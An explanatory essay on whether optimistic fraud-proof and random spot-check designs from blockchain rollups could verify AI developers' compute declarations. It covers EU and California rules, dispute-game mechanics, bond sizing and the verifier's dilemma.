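# Random spot-checks of AI compute declarations: do optimistic fraud-proof designs transfer?

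## What is a compute declaration, and who might check it?

A compute declaration is a statement by an AI developer or cloud provider of how much computing it used for AI, and for what. "Compute" means processing, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip use. Regulators took an interest in it because the compute that goes into a model roughly tracks how capable the model is. A developer can also estimate it before release, and outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give these reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but add that the link between compute and capability has weakened as training methods have changed.

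Most such declarations rest on trust, since repeating a months-long training run to check one would cost about as much as the original run. Blockchain engineers faced a similar problem, because it is impractical for thousands of computers to repeat every computation. Some blockchains now use optimistic verification, which means they accept a claimed result by default, give anyone a fixed period to disprove it, and take a deposit from whoever made a false claim. A regulator could similarly accept declarations of AI compute, examine a few at random, and punish false ones. How well that would work depends a good deal on what a declaration claims, who has a reason to misstate it, and what an auditor could examine.

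### Counting operations and hours

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A GPU-hour is one hour in which someone occupies one GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work, however much arithmetic the chip does. Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP therefore requires an assumption about how many operations each GPU performed per hour.

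During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running data through it. Inference means using the finished model to produce answers. For a standard language model, inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes roughly six, because after each forward pass the computer also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change.

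The European Commission (2025) gives two ways of estimating a training run in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak which the chips achieved. Among the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model, "Model H", with one billion parameters and 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes that the chips reached half of that:

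370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

(The Commission puts it at 6.5 × 10²³.) At the same rate, a run at the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

The other method calculates compute from the model and its training data. For large language models of the usual design, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, Model H, with one billion parameters, would have had to train on some 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, three times as many as the Commission lists for any other language model. The developer may have used that much text, but more likely the chips ran well below half speed, or many of the hours went on something other than ordinary training passes. Erben and colleagues include agreement between the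 two methods among the possible ways of verifying a declaration, and checking it takes little effort. But an auditor who finds a mismatch like this one can only ask more questions, and must rely on the developer for the answers.

A declaration also depends on what counts as training. For models near the threshold, the Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public artificial data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for a failed experiment in generating artificial data does not count if the developer discards the results. Neither does compute for safety evaluations, for exploratory research that only taught the staff something, or for training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Whether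 the same operations on the same chips count can therefore depend on what the developer meant to do with them and what happened afterwards, neither of which a meter on a chip records.

The Commission also allows an error of 30% either way, measured against the reported figure, as long as the estimate reflects the provider's best judgement. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold, after using as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over it. An auditor who found that gap would not have shown that the provider lied or broke the estimating rule.

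### Three kinds of claim, and who gains from bending them

The simplest declaration states the total compute used for one model. Where a legal duty starts at a threshold, a developer just above it gains by understating the total. Developers can also have reasons to overstate it. A start-up may want to impress investors, and a developer can pad a declared model's total with chip-hours spent on an undeclared one. An auditor who looks only for understatement would miss the padding.

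A company may instead declare how it divides its compute between uses such as training, inference, research and safety work. How it might misreport this depends on the audience. Companies usually book the cost of serving paying customers against revenue, and the cost of training as research spending, so one that labels some of its inference as research shows investors a better profit margin on each sale. Under a treaty that capped training, the same company would want to label training as inference. A company that has promised a share of its compute to safety benefits from defining "safety" too broadly, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. Relabelling need not change the company's total compute, so an auditor with a perfect count of GPU-hours could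 miss it, which is a problem for any scheme to verify disclosures of compute allocation.

A cloud provider can declare how much compute its customers use. A provider that rents out chips by the hour knows how many hours a customer used, on which chips, and what it charged, but often not what the customer ran. The two parties have opposing interests in the invoice, since the provider gains from billing extra hours and the customer has to pay for them. In a report to a regulator, both have a reason to understate usage, because the customer would rather avoid scrutiny and the provider would rather keep the customer. A customer can also split one training run across several providers, each of which then truthfully reports a modest amount of compute.

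### What the law requires in December 2026

The clearest legal duty to state a compute figure is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which obliges its provider to evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the notification must include the estimated compute and the estimation method.

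PPC Land also reports that the duty extends to the planning stage, because a developer has to set aside chips for a large run long before it starts. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty be triggered when a developer commits the resources. Early notice is useful to a regulator, but it makes some of these declarations forecasts, which an auditor cannot test by examining a computation that hasn't happened yet. Such a declaration would need a second, final figure before an auditor could check it.

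The Commission's guidelines are CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes as non-binding, though they will guide enforcement.

They are not binding on their own, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

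Erben and colleagues cover checking in more detail. They are outside experts who wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and their advice is not official policy. Besides comparing the two estimates, they discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters. They treat verifying declared amounts and searching for undeclared training runs as separate problems.

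California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, instead uses compute to determine which models it covers. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must calculate its compute to know whether the law applies, but it need not publish the figure. The transparency report required for each new model includes items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and for large developers summaries of risk assessments, but not compute. The law's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their own safety frameworks. A false compute figure would break it only if it made one of those statements misleading. Developers therefore have a reason to undercount their compute,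 but the law requires no declaration that anyone could audit.

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed "know-your-customer" rules, modeled on those in banking, that would require US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A new order in June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily.

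Companies can also declare compute in filings required by securities law. Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public, makes an allocation declaration in dollars by splitting the company's compute spending between uses. Dollars convert poorly into FLOP, since companies pay different prices for the same chip-hour. But the filing has a firmer legal footing than a blog post or a voluntary pledge, because investors in the United States can sue over a registration statement that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. An accounting firm also audits the financial statements in such a filing. It would normally test invoices, contracts and the company's rule for dividing shared costs, but would have little reason to find out what a given cluster was computing at a given time.

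### Candidates for the job of auditor

In the EU, checking compute declarations falls to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It plans to focus on whether companies that signed its code of practice follow it, and warns that companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information. Firms that build products on another company's model may file a complaint against that company, but they must give reasons. This is the closest thing in the Act to the open challenge that blockchains rely on, though a firm that only uses a model can't easily tell how much compute went into it.

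American developers have promised to bring in their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The dates came in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The dated commitments deal with safety teams, controls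 and board reviews, with no mention of compute.

Such an auditor could later check compute too, but the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells this sort of assessment and so has an interest in stricter qualifications. But the complaint is still valid for spot-checks, which won't deter a company that can choose a lenient examiner and narrow the scope.

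California has started to write the missing rules. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the auditor. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. However, SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor, and the criteria and independence rules won't help much if none do.

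Payment is also awkward because examining AI systems can take a lot of compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). To repeat even 1% of a training run at the EU threshold, an auditor would need about 56,000 H100-hours on chips that the developer does not control.

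### What there is to check

Suppose a developer declares three training runs that used four million GPU-hours in total. The declaration is accurate if those runs took place as described and used that much compute, and complete if there were no other runs. An accurate declaration can therefore still omit the developer's largest model. Baker and colleagues organise their account of verification around this distinction. For declared uses of compute, they want an auditor to confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed. For undeclared uses, the auditor has to account for the capacity of every known data centre and establish that there are no hidden ones.

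Proposals for testing accuracy often use two tools. The first is a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's string. During training, a developer could save a snapshot of the model every thousand steps and immediately hand over its fingerprint, keeping the snapshot itself private. If an auditor later asks for snapshot 41, the developer has to produce the file that matches the fingerprint and cannot substitute another. If the record is something an outsider could guess, such as a single number, the developer adds a long random string before fingerprinting it. Otherwise the outsider could fingerprint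 every plausible number and look for the match. A commitment does not show that a record is true, because a developer can commit to an invented log as easily as to a real one, provided it invents the log before the fingerprint is due.

Re-execution tests whether the record is true. The auditor takes snapshot 41 and the training data for the next thousand steps, runs those steps again on trusted chips, and compares the result with snapshot 42. A close match is evidence that this stretch of the run happened as declared. The match will rarely be exact, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. If the developer could not predict which stretch the auditor would pick, a few such tests also provide some evidence about the whole run.

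Re-execution cannot detect a run that the developer never declared, because there are no snapshots to request. Baker and colleagues therefore pair it with sensors, such as power meters, that would estimate all the computing in a data centre. The declared workloads would have to add up to that estimate. Parts of that technology do not exist yet, and meters cover only the buildings where they are installed. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could help to find the others, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

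## How do optimistic fraud proofs catch a false claim?

An optimistic fraud proof relies on a challenger who has already repeated the whole computation. The challenger leads a referee to the exact step where the claim goes wrong, and the referee checks only that step. An auditor doing random spot-checks may miss the error, because they re-run only a few stretches of the computation.

Optimistic rollups are the best-known users of the method. A rollup runs transactions outside a blockchain, usually Ethereum, and posts the results to it. The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in assets in February 2025, according to Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. Someone who posted a false result could credit themselves with money that nobody had deposited, then withdraw it from other users' deposits.

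### One dispute from start to finish

On Arbitrum, a declarer posts a claim to Ethereum about once an hour. The claim starts from the last confirmed state (the complete contents of the system's memory, including everyone's balance) and gives a fingerprint of the state that the latest transactions produce. The declarer also deposits a bond of 3,600 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $9 million in October 2024.

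According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, a guide to its current dispute protocol, anyone then has about 6.4 days to challenge the claim by posting a different result and a bond. If nobody does, the claim becomes final and the declarer can withdraw their bond. If somebody does, Ethereum holds two conflicting results, and repeating the whole computation to check which is right would be far too expensive.

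Suppose the disputed computation has 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The two parties agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one, so their records must diverge somewhere in between. The declarer posts a fingerprint of the state at the halfway point. If it matches the fingerprint from the challenger's own record, the records diverge in the second half, and otherwise they diverge in the first. The parties then repeat the procedure on the half that contains the divergence.

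If the records first differ just after step 700 billion, their fingerprints match at step 550 billion, differ at 825 billion, match at 687 billion and differ at 756 billion. After these four halvings, the dispute covers the 69 billion steps between the last two points. Ten halvings leave about a billion steps, 20 leave about a million, 30 leave 1,024, and 40 leave one.

By then the parties agree on the state just before a single step and disagree on the state just after it. Ethereum runs that step itself, using only the few values in memory that one instruction of a simple machine reads. The parties supply those values, along with evidence that the values belong to the agreed state. The evidence comes from a Merkle tree, a commitment built in layers. Someone fingerprints every item in a record, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint is left.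 Showing that a value sits at a given place in a record of a trillion items takes about 40 fingerprints, one per layer.

The result of the step can match only one of the two claims. The party whose claim is wrong loses its bond, and the honest party gets its bond back.

Doubling the length of a computation adds just one halving, so 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for AI models, would need only 84. If the parties post 1,024 intermediate fingerprints in each round, a trillion steps take four rounds instead of 40. But halving reduces only the referee's work, because a challenger must still run the computation up to a midpoint to tell whether that midpoint is right.

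Recording a fingerprint of the state after every instruction would slow the computation badly, so Arbitrum's parties start with coarse records. They first narrow the dispute to one block of transactions, then to a range of 2²³ instructions (about eight million), and finally to a single instruction. The second and third steps require further bonds of 555 ETH and 79 ETH, respectively.

### From hired clouds to open blockchains

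The game is older than Ethereum. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that by the late 1980s Uriel Feige and others had begun to study a weak referee who hears competing parties, at least one of them honest. In 2011 and 2013, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum turned the idea into practical protocols, which they called "refereed delegation of computation". In these protocols, a customer hires several cloud providers to do the same job and assumes that at least one will do it correctly. If the answers differ, the customer uses halving to find out who is wrong.

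Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, brought the game to Ethereum under the name Truebit. They came up with the game independently but credit the earlier trio with the essential idea. In Truebit, a customer posts a task, a solver chosen by lottery posts an answer and a deposit, and anyone may challenge the answer. Ethereum's miners, who ran the network at the time, judge the last step. Each move has a time limit, and a party that misses it loses at once, so a cheat can't stall forever.

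Truebit did not rely on hired cloud providers, and Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to expect an honest volunteer to check strangers' work without pay. They planned to insert deliberate errors and pay people for finding them. They were less worried that someone might keep a challenger's messages off the blockchain. Although they recognised that this could make Ethereum accept false answers, they assumed it would not happen because miners couldn't easily see what a given transaction was for.

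Coutinho (2024) points out in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* that Arbitrum's first protocol also followed Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. Optimism's version lets anyone make the next move on behalf of any claim, but requires a bond for every move.

### Attackers with many identities or a lot of money

A customer who hires five clouds knows there are five, but on an open blockchain one attacker can pose as a thousand different people, which engineers call a Sybil attack. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains why this breaks the original game. If the honest party meets its opponents one after another, every extra identity adds another dispute, and the result may not become final for years. If it meets them all at once, it can run out of computers or money. Arbitrum at first let only approved validators take part because, as it acknowledged in 2023, anyone willing to keep losing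 bonds could otherwise have delayed withdrawals.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022), written for the rollup project Cartesi, makes an attacker's identities compete with each other without letting the attacker discredit a correct result. In the original game, a claim is only a final result, so an attacker could post the correct one and deliberately lose while defending it. The 2022 design requires each party to commit at the outset to the state after every step, and every midpoint it posts later must match that commitment. Nobody can then misrepresent a correct claim, which Coutinho describes as revealing lies instead of just liars. Anyone who agrees with a correct claim can also help defend it.

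Cartesi used this to run a knockout tournament. Each round eliminates half the claims, so the honest side has to play about ten matches against an attacker with 1,000 identities, instead of 1,000. But each match could take about a week, so a withdrawal could be delayed by about ten weeks.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) prioritizes speed by resolving disputes over all the claims at the same time. The protocol went live on Arbitrum in February 2025. A claim wins once it has spent about seven days in total without a rival countering it. A last-minute challenge can therefore extend the wait to about 14 days, plus two days in which a committee called the Security Council can step in. An attacker can't extend it further by adding more identities.

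The honest side must post bonds to get that speed. An attacker who posts ten bonds at one level of the dispute can force the defender to post ten at the next level down, so Arbitrum made each bond six or seven times as large as the one below it. Arbitrum estimates that a defender needs $1 for every $6.46 an attacker spends, or about $155 million against an attacker willing to lose $1 billion. Raising the ratio of attacker to defender spending to 1,000 would require an opening bond of a million ETH.

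Coutinho, who works on Cartesi's rival system, objects that a successful attacker could take everything in the rollup, while a successful defender wins none of it. It would be unwise to expect defenders to raise that much money. Arbitrum replies that people with deposits on the chain have plenty to lose, and that they can pool small sums in a contract that posts the bond for them. That is a fair reply if enough depositors notice in time. Optimism's defenders are in a weaker position. Nehab and colleagues estimate that these defenders need funds equal to at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to burn.

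Arbitrum set its opening bond high enough to discourage people from delaying others' withdrawals, but far below the amount a thief could steal. In October 2024 its deposits came to about $3.4 billion, and at 5% interest an extra week's wait would have cost their owners about $3.3 million. The bond is nearly three times that cost, but under 0.3% of the deposits. Preventing theft therefore depends on someone with enough money challenging the false claim, in which case the challenger will win.

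Dave, Cartesi's newer design, needs far less money. It pairs claims off in short rounds and eliminates a claim only after it has lost more often than blocked messages could explain. The honest side's costs grow with the logarithm of the attacker's spending, and a dispute ends within two to five challenge windows. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup argues that this design lets attackers delay withdrawals too cheaply. Shoup helped to design BoLD, so neither side of this argument is neutral. With the 3 ETH bond proposed for Dave, one false claim adds 1.75 days to the usual seven, and eight false claims bring the total to 12 days. If everybody on Arbitrum wanted to withdraw at once, the extra 1.75 days would cost them about 200 ETH in lost interest. For an ordinary week's withdrawals, Shoup puts the cost at only 1.4 ETH, which a 3 ETH bond would cover.

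Other designs mix these approaches. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a tournament for systems that move coins between Bitcoin and other blockchains, in which the honest side pays for each round with the bonds it won in the previous one. Shoup suggests that a challenged declarer could skip most of the game by posting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. At April 2025 prices, such a proof for an hour of Arbitrum's transactions would cost less than 1 ETH. Proving every hour's transactions, disputed or not, could cost about $14 million a year, so accepting claims by default would still save a lot of money.

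### Why the window is usually a week

The dispute game takes at most a day. The rest of the week-long challenge period allows for someone blocking the challenger's moves. L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of rollups, gives the usual reasoning in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*. If a majority of Ethereum's validators, the participants who decide which transactions go through, blocked every move the challenger made, the community would need about a day to notice and five more to agree on and install a version of Ethereum that excludes those validators. That leaves a day for the dispute. Each party has its own clock, which runs only during its turn, so an attacker can't use up the challenger's time by moving slowly.

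Bribery doesn't require a majority. Every 12 seconds, one participant chooses the contents of Ethereum's next block. A challenger offers this person a tip for including its move, and an attacker who sees the offer can pay at least as much to have the move left out. In the simplest model that Berger and colleagues study, the window has T blocks, the defender must get N moves in, the defender's budget is D and the attacker's is A. The attacker can guarantee victory exactly when:

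A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

The defender's best plan is to offer D/N in every block, which it can afford to pay N times. To win, the attacker must keep the defender out of T − N + 1 blocks, paying at least D/N for each. If the defender offers more in some blocks, the attacker can let those offers through and block the rest, and the defender will run out of money before making N moves.

An honest party in an Arbitrum dispute may need to make about 60 moves, and a week has about 50,000 blocks, so an attacker trying to shut out those moves needs about 830 times the defender's budget. Berger and colleagues suppose an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly the value of everything on Arbitrum at the time. The defender would then need about $12 million. They also estimate that 2% of the people who choose which transactions go into blocks use default software that takes the highest fees. To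 shut a move out of those blocks, the attacker has to fill nearly the whole block with expensive transactions, so the defender would need only $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, about 20 people could each insert the move, and the defender would need less than $1 million.

Shortening the window weakens this advantage. By the same basic formula, the defender needs about $17 million with a five-day window and about $84 million with a one-day window.

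There is still pressure to shorten the window. Many users get their money early from firms that charge a fee and wait out the window themselves, and a shorter window frees those firms' capital sooner. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* gives this as the reason Base cut its window from seven days to five. The change took effect on 25 June 2026, according to Base's *Overview*. Base allows withdrawals after one day if a claim comes with both a secure-hardware proof and a zero-knowledge proof.

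L2BEAT has accepted a five-day challenge period for what it calls Stage 1 rollups, where a security council can overrule the proof system. Its *Stage 1 update* excludes attacks by a majority of validators, then allows four days for network failures and one for bribery. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, has argued that one or two days would be enough for these rollups. Stage 2 rollups, which are supposed to run without such human intervention, still need seven days.

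The single day for bribery is the weakest part of that calculation. L2BEAT estimates that a defender with $14 million could get one transaction through in a day against an attacker spending $100 billion. At that rate, sixty moves would cost about $840 million. L2BEAT's preparatory post, *Cont*, assumes that the first successful challenge would extend the window to seven days, in which case it is right to count only one transaction. But L2BEAT announced the five-day minimum without requiring such an extension. A defender would normally have the other four days too, unless a network failure had used them up.

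### Faults in working systems

Optimism's fraud-proof system went live on 10 June 2024, and a bug came to light on 16 August. When a bug is found, the Optimism Foundation can switch the system off and let trusted parties post results instead. According to L2BEAT's *Stages update*, a dishonest foundation could misuse this power by switching off the proofs, bribing four of the 13 security council members to do nothing, posting a false result, and taking the deposits seven days later.

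Arbitrum's challenge window was six days and eight hours instead of seven days. The developers had assumed that Ethereum would produce a block every 13 seconds, but the interval later fell to 12. They planned to correct the window when they installed BoLD but never did. Neither fault required anyone to post a false claim, and a bond doesn't prevent such mistakes. This is one reason rollups keep human committees in reserve.

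Arbitrum offers a tool that replays real halving games recorded on a blockchain, so people have used the procedure outside research papers. Shoup expects a rollup to have no active challenge almost all of the time. A record with few challenges is hard to interpret, because the bonds may be deterring fraud or nobody may have made a serious attempt yet.

### Six conditions

An optimistic system can catch and deter false claims only under these conditions:

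1. Every challenger can get the inputs. Arbitrum's transactions are on Ethereum in compressed form, so anyone can rebuild the chain and compare results. Without the inputs, a challenger could suspect that a claim was false but couldn't compute a single midpoint.

2. The computation always gives the same result. If two honest runs could differ, halving would lead to a step where neither party had lied, and the referee would take a bond from one of them anyway.

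3. The referee can run one step. The step has to be small enough for the referee to repeat, and the parties have to be able to show it the few pieces of data that the step uses.

4. At least one challenger is watching. That challenger must have repeated the computation, must have enough money to see the dispute through, and must be able to get its moves to the referee in time.

5. The declarer posts a bond in advance that exceeds the gain from a false claim. On Arbitrum, the gain in question is what an attacker could get out of a delay, because a capable challenger would defeat an attempt at theft. If challengers might fail to appear, the bond would have to cover some of the value of a successful theft too.

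6. The outcome can wait until the window closes. A rollup holds back withdrawals for the whole period, so a thief whose claim fails leaves with nothing. If the money went out on the first day, a fraud proof on the sixth could take the bond but could not bring back the deposits.

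## Will anyone check when fraud is rare and checking costs money?

A challenger pays to repeat a computation whether or not the claim is false, but earns a reward only if it is. If bonds deter nearly everyone from lying, challengers earn almost nothing and have a reason to stop checking. Once they stop, lying becomes profitable again. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a forum post, compares this to paying police per crime solved, which would leave no police. Computer scientists have called this problem the verifier's dilemma since at least 2015. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for a split in Bitcoin's network on 4 July of that year that temporarily disrupted the whole system.

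### Why some lying and some checking persist

In a simple model, one declarer decides whether to lie and one challenger decides whether to check, without either seeing the other's choice. The declarer gains G from a lie that nobody catches and loses a bond S if the challenger catches it. The challenger pays c to check, earns R for catching a lie, and loses L if a lie gets through, perhaps because the challenger has money in the system. A check always catches a lie if there is one.

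| | Declarer lies | Declarer tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger checks** | Challenger R − c, declarer −S | Challenger −c, declarer 0 |
| **Challenger doesn't check** | Challenger −L, declarer G | Challenger 0, declarer 0 |

If the declarer never lies, the challenger saves money by never checking. But then the declarer could gain G by lying every time. The challenger would respond by checking every time (as long as c is less than R + L), and the declarer would go back to telling the truth. Both sides therefore act at random in the only Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

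Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options. If the declarer lies with probability q, checking earns the challenger qR − c on average, and not checking earns it −qL. These are equal when:

q = c / (R + L)

If the challenger checks with probability k, a lie earns the declarer (1 − k)G − kS on average, and the truth earns it nothing. These are equal when:

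k = G / (G + S)

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) derives this result for rollups. Mamageishvili and Felten both work at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. Li's *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms* has a slightly different version, in which a liar who gets caught pays the penalty but keeps the gain, so k is G/S. Real people don't decide at random whether to lie, so q and k are better read as long-run rates. Mamageishvili and Felten also expect real systems to do better than the equilibrium, because altruism or concern for their reputation leads some people to check.

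Suppose a false compute declaration is worth $10 million to a developer, and the bond is also $10 million. A challenger earns $1.5 million for catching a lie and loses $500,000 if a lie gets through. Each check costs the challenger $100,000, which at $2 per chip-hour is a little less than the cost of repeating 1% of a training run at the EU threshold. The developer then lies in 5% of its declarations and the challenger checks half of them, so 2.5% of all declarations are lies that nobody catches.

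The dilemma is much milder on a rollup. Mamageishvili and Felten assume that a check costs $1, that the $1 million bond goes entirely to the challenger, that the challenger has $100,000 at stake, and that a thief could take $1 billion. At those values, fewer than one claim in a million is false. The difference comes mostly from the cost of checking, which is high for a training run.

### A larger bond can mean less checking

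If the developer's bond rises from $10 million to $40 million and nothing else changes, the challenger checks only 20% of declarations instead of 50%, because a smaller risk of losing the larger bond is enough to deter the developer. But the developer still lies 5% of the time, since the bond, S, does not appear in the formula for the lying rate, q. Uncaught lies therefore rise from 2.5% of declarations to 4%. To make lying rarer, a regulator would have to make checks cheaper or give the challenger more to win or lose.

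One way to do that is to pay the challenger a share of the bond. The original reward was 15% of the bond. At that share, the challenger would receive $6 million from a $40 million bond. Lies would fall to about 1.5% of declarations, and uncaught lies to 1.2%.

Even this doesn't always work. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the challenger receives the whole bond, yet raising the bond makes an uncaught lie more likely until the bond reaches √(G × L), and less likely beyond that point. With their rollup figures, the turning point is $10 million, ten times the bond they assume. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a summary on Arbitrum's research forum, lists a larger bond among the ways to make failure less likely, without this qualification. *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) recommends a smaller deposit because, in its model, a larger one increases the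 expected loss in the worst equilibrium.

A challenger's actual reward can be much smaller than the forfeited bond. According to *Hollow Victory*, a dishonest declarer can push the reward close to zero, and Arbitrum guarantees the winner of a dispute only 1% of the forfeited bond.

### The theorem in the opML paper

The same game appears in work on AI. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that accepts a model's output by default and lets anyone dispute it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) places it among several recent optimistic protocols for machine learning.

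In the opML theorem, C is the cost of running the model, which is also the cost of checking it. B is what the submitter gains from cheating if nobody objects, and S is the stake it loses if somebody does. R is the validator's reward for a successful challenge and L its loss if cheating succeeds. In equilibrium the submitter cheats with probability C/(R + L), and the validator checks with probability (B + C)/(B + S). (The theorem as printed has R + S in the second denominator, but the paper's own proof gives B + S.)

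The cheating rate is the same as before. The formula for the checking rate has an extra C because an honest submitter pays to run the model, while a cheat can make up an answer and save the money. With the figures for the false compute declaration, the validator would check 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. The simpler formula suits compute declarations better because a developer that understates a training run has already paid for it.

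Conway and colleagues also point out that a submitter who cheats slightly less often than C/(R + L) will never face a check. If a developer lied in 4% of its declarations, a check that cost the challenger $100,000 would return only $80,000 on average. The challenger would have to know how often the developer lies to work this out, but a long record without scandals could also lead it not to check.

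### Free-riding among challengers

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, adding challengers does not change the chance that at least one of them checks, because each can leave the work to the others. Challengers also have to share the reward, so lies must become more common before checking is worth the cost. In their rollup example, going from one challenger to 12 cuts each challenger's checking rate from 99.9% to 44% and makes false claims almost six times as common. With the compute figures used above and a $10 million bond, ten challengers would each check about 7% of declarations, and the developer would lie in about 7% of them instead of 5%.

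They conclude that a rollup should have as few challengers as possible, with perhaps a spare or two in case one goes offline. Liu and Zeng recommend more challengers, under different rules for rewards and fines, so the best number seems to depend on those rules. But Liu and Zeng also find that some challengers may never check, and that this can be an improvement. If there are two challengers and the fine for missing a false claim is small enough, the declarer lies less often when only one of them ever checks, because that challenger no longer has to share the reward.

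Li claims that with enough challengers, there is an equilibrium in which every attacker attacks and nobody monitors. Liu and Zeng reject this, and I think they are right, because a single challenger who started checking would collect the whole reward.

Rollups have so far worked better than these models predict. Li argues that this is because rollups have come to depend on trust. Arbitrum's documentation assumes at least one well-behaved, active validator. Ethereum dropped its rewards for reporting validators who break the rules, and the documentation for one of its main programs describes running the detection software as altruistic. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because rollups restricted who could post claims.

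### Planted errors

Truebit's designers considered two simpler remedies before settling on planted errors. The first was to pay people for checking, but someone could take the fee and approve everything. The second was to pay only for errors found, but that would not attract anyone who expected to find none. Truebit therefore sometimes makes a solver submit a wrong answer, by paying for the wrong answer and penalising the right one, and gives a large prize to whoever catches it.

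Mamageishvili and Felten note that, in theory, if the system's designer plants false claims more often than c/(R + L), checking always pays, so real liars always face a check. In the compute example, more than one in 20 declarations would have to be planted. If only one in 1,000 were, the challenger's reward and avoided loss (R + L) would have to exceed $100 million for checking to pay.

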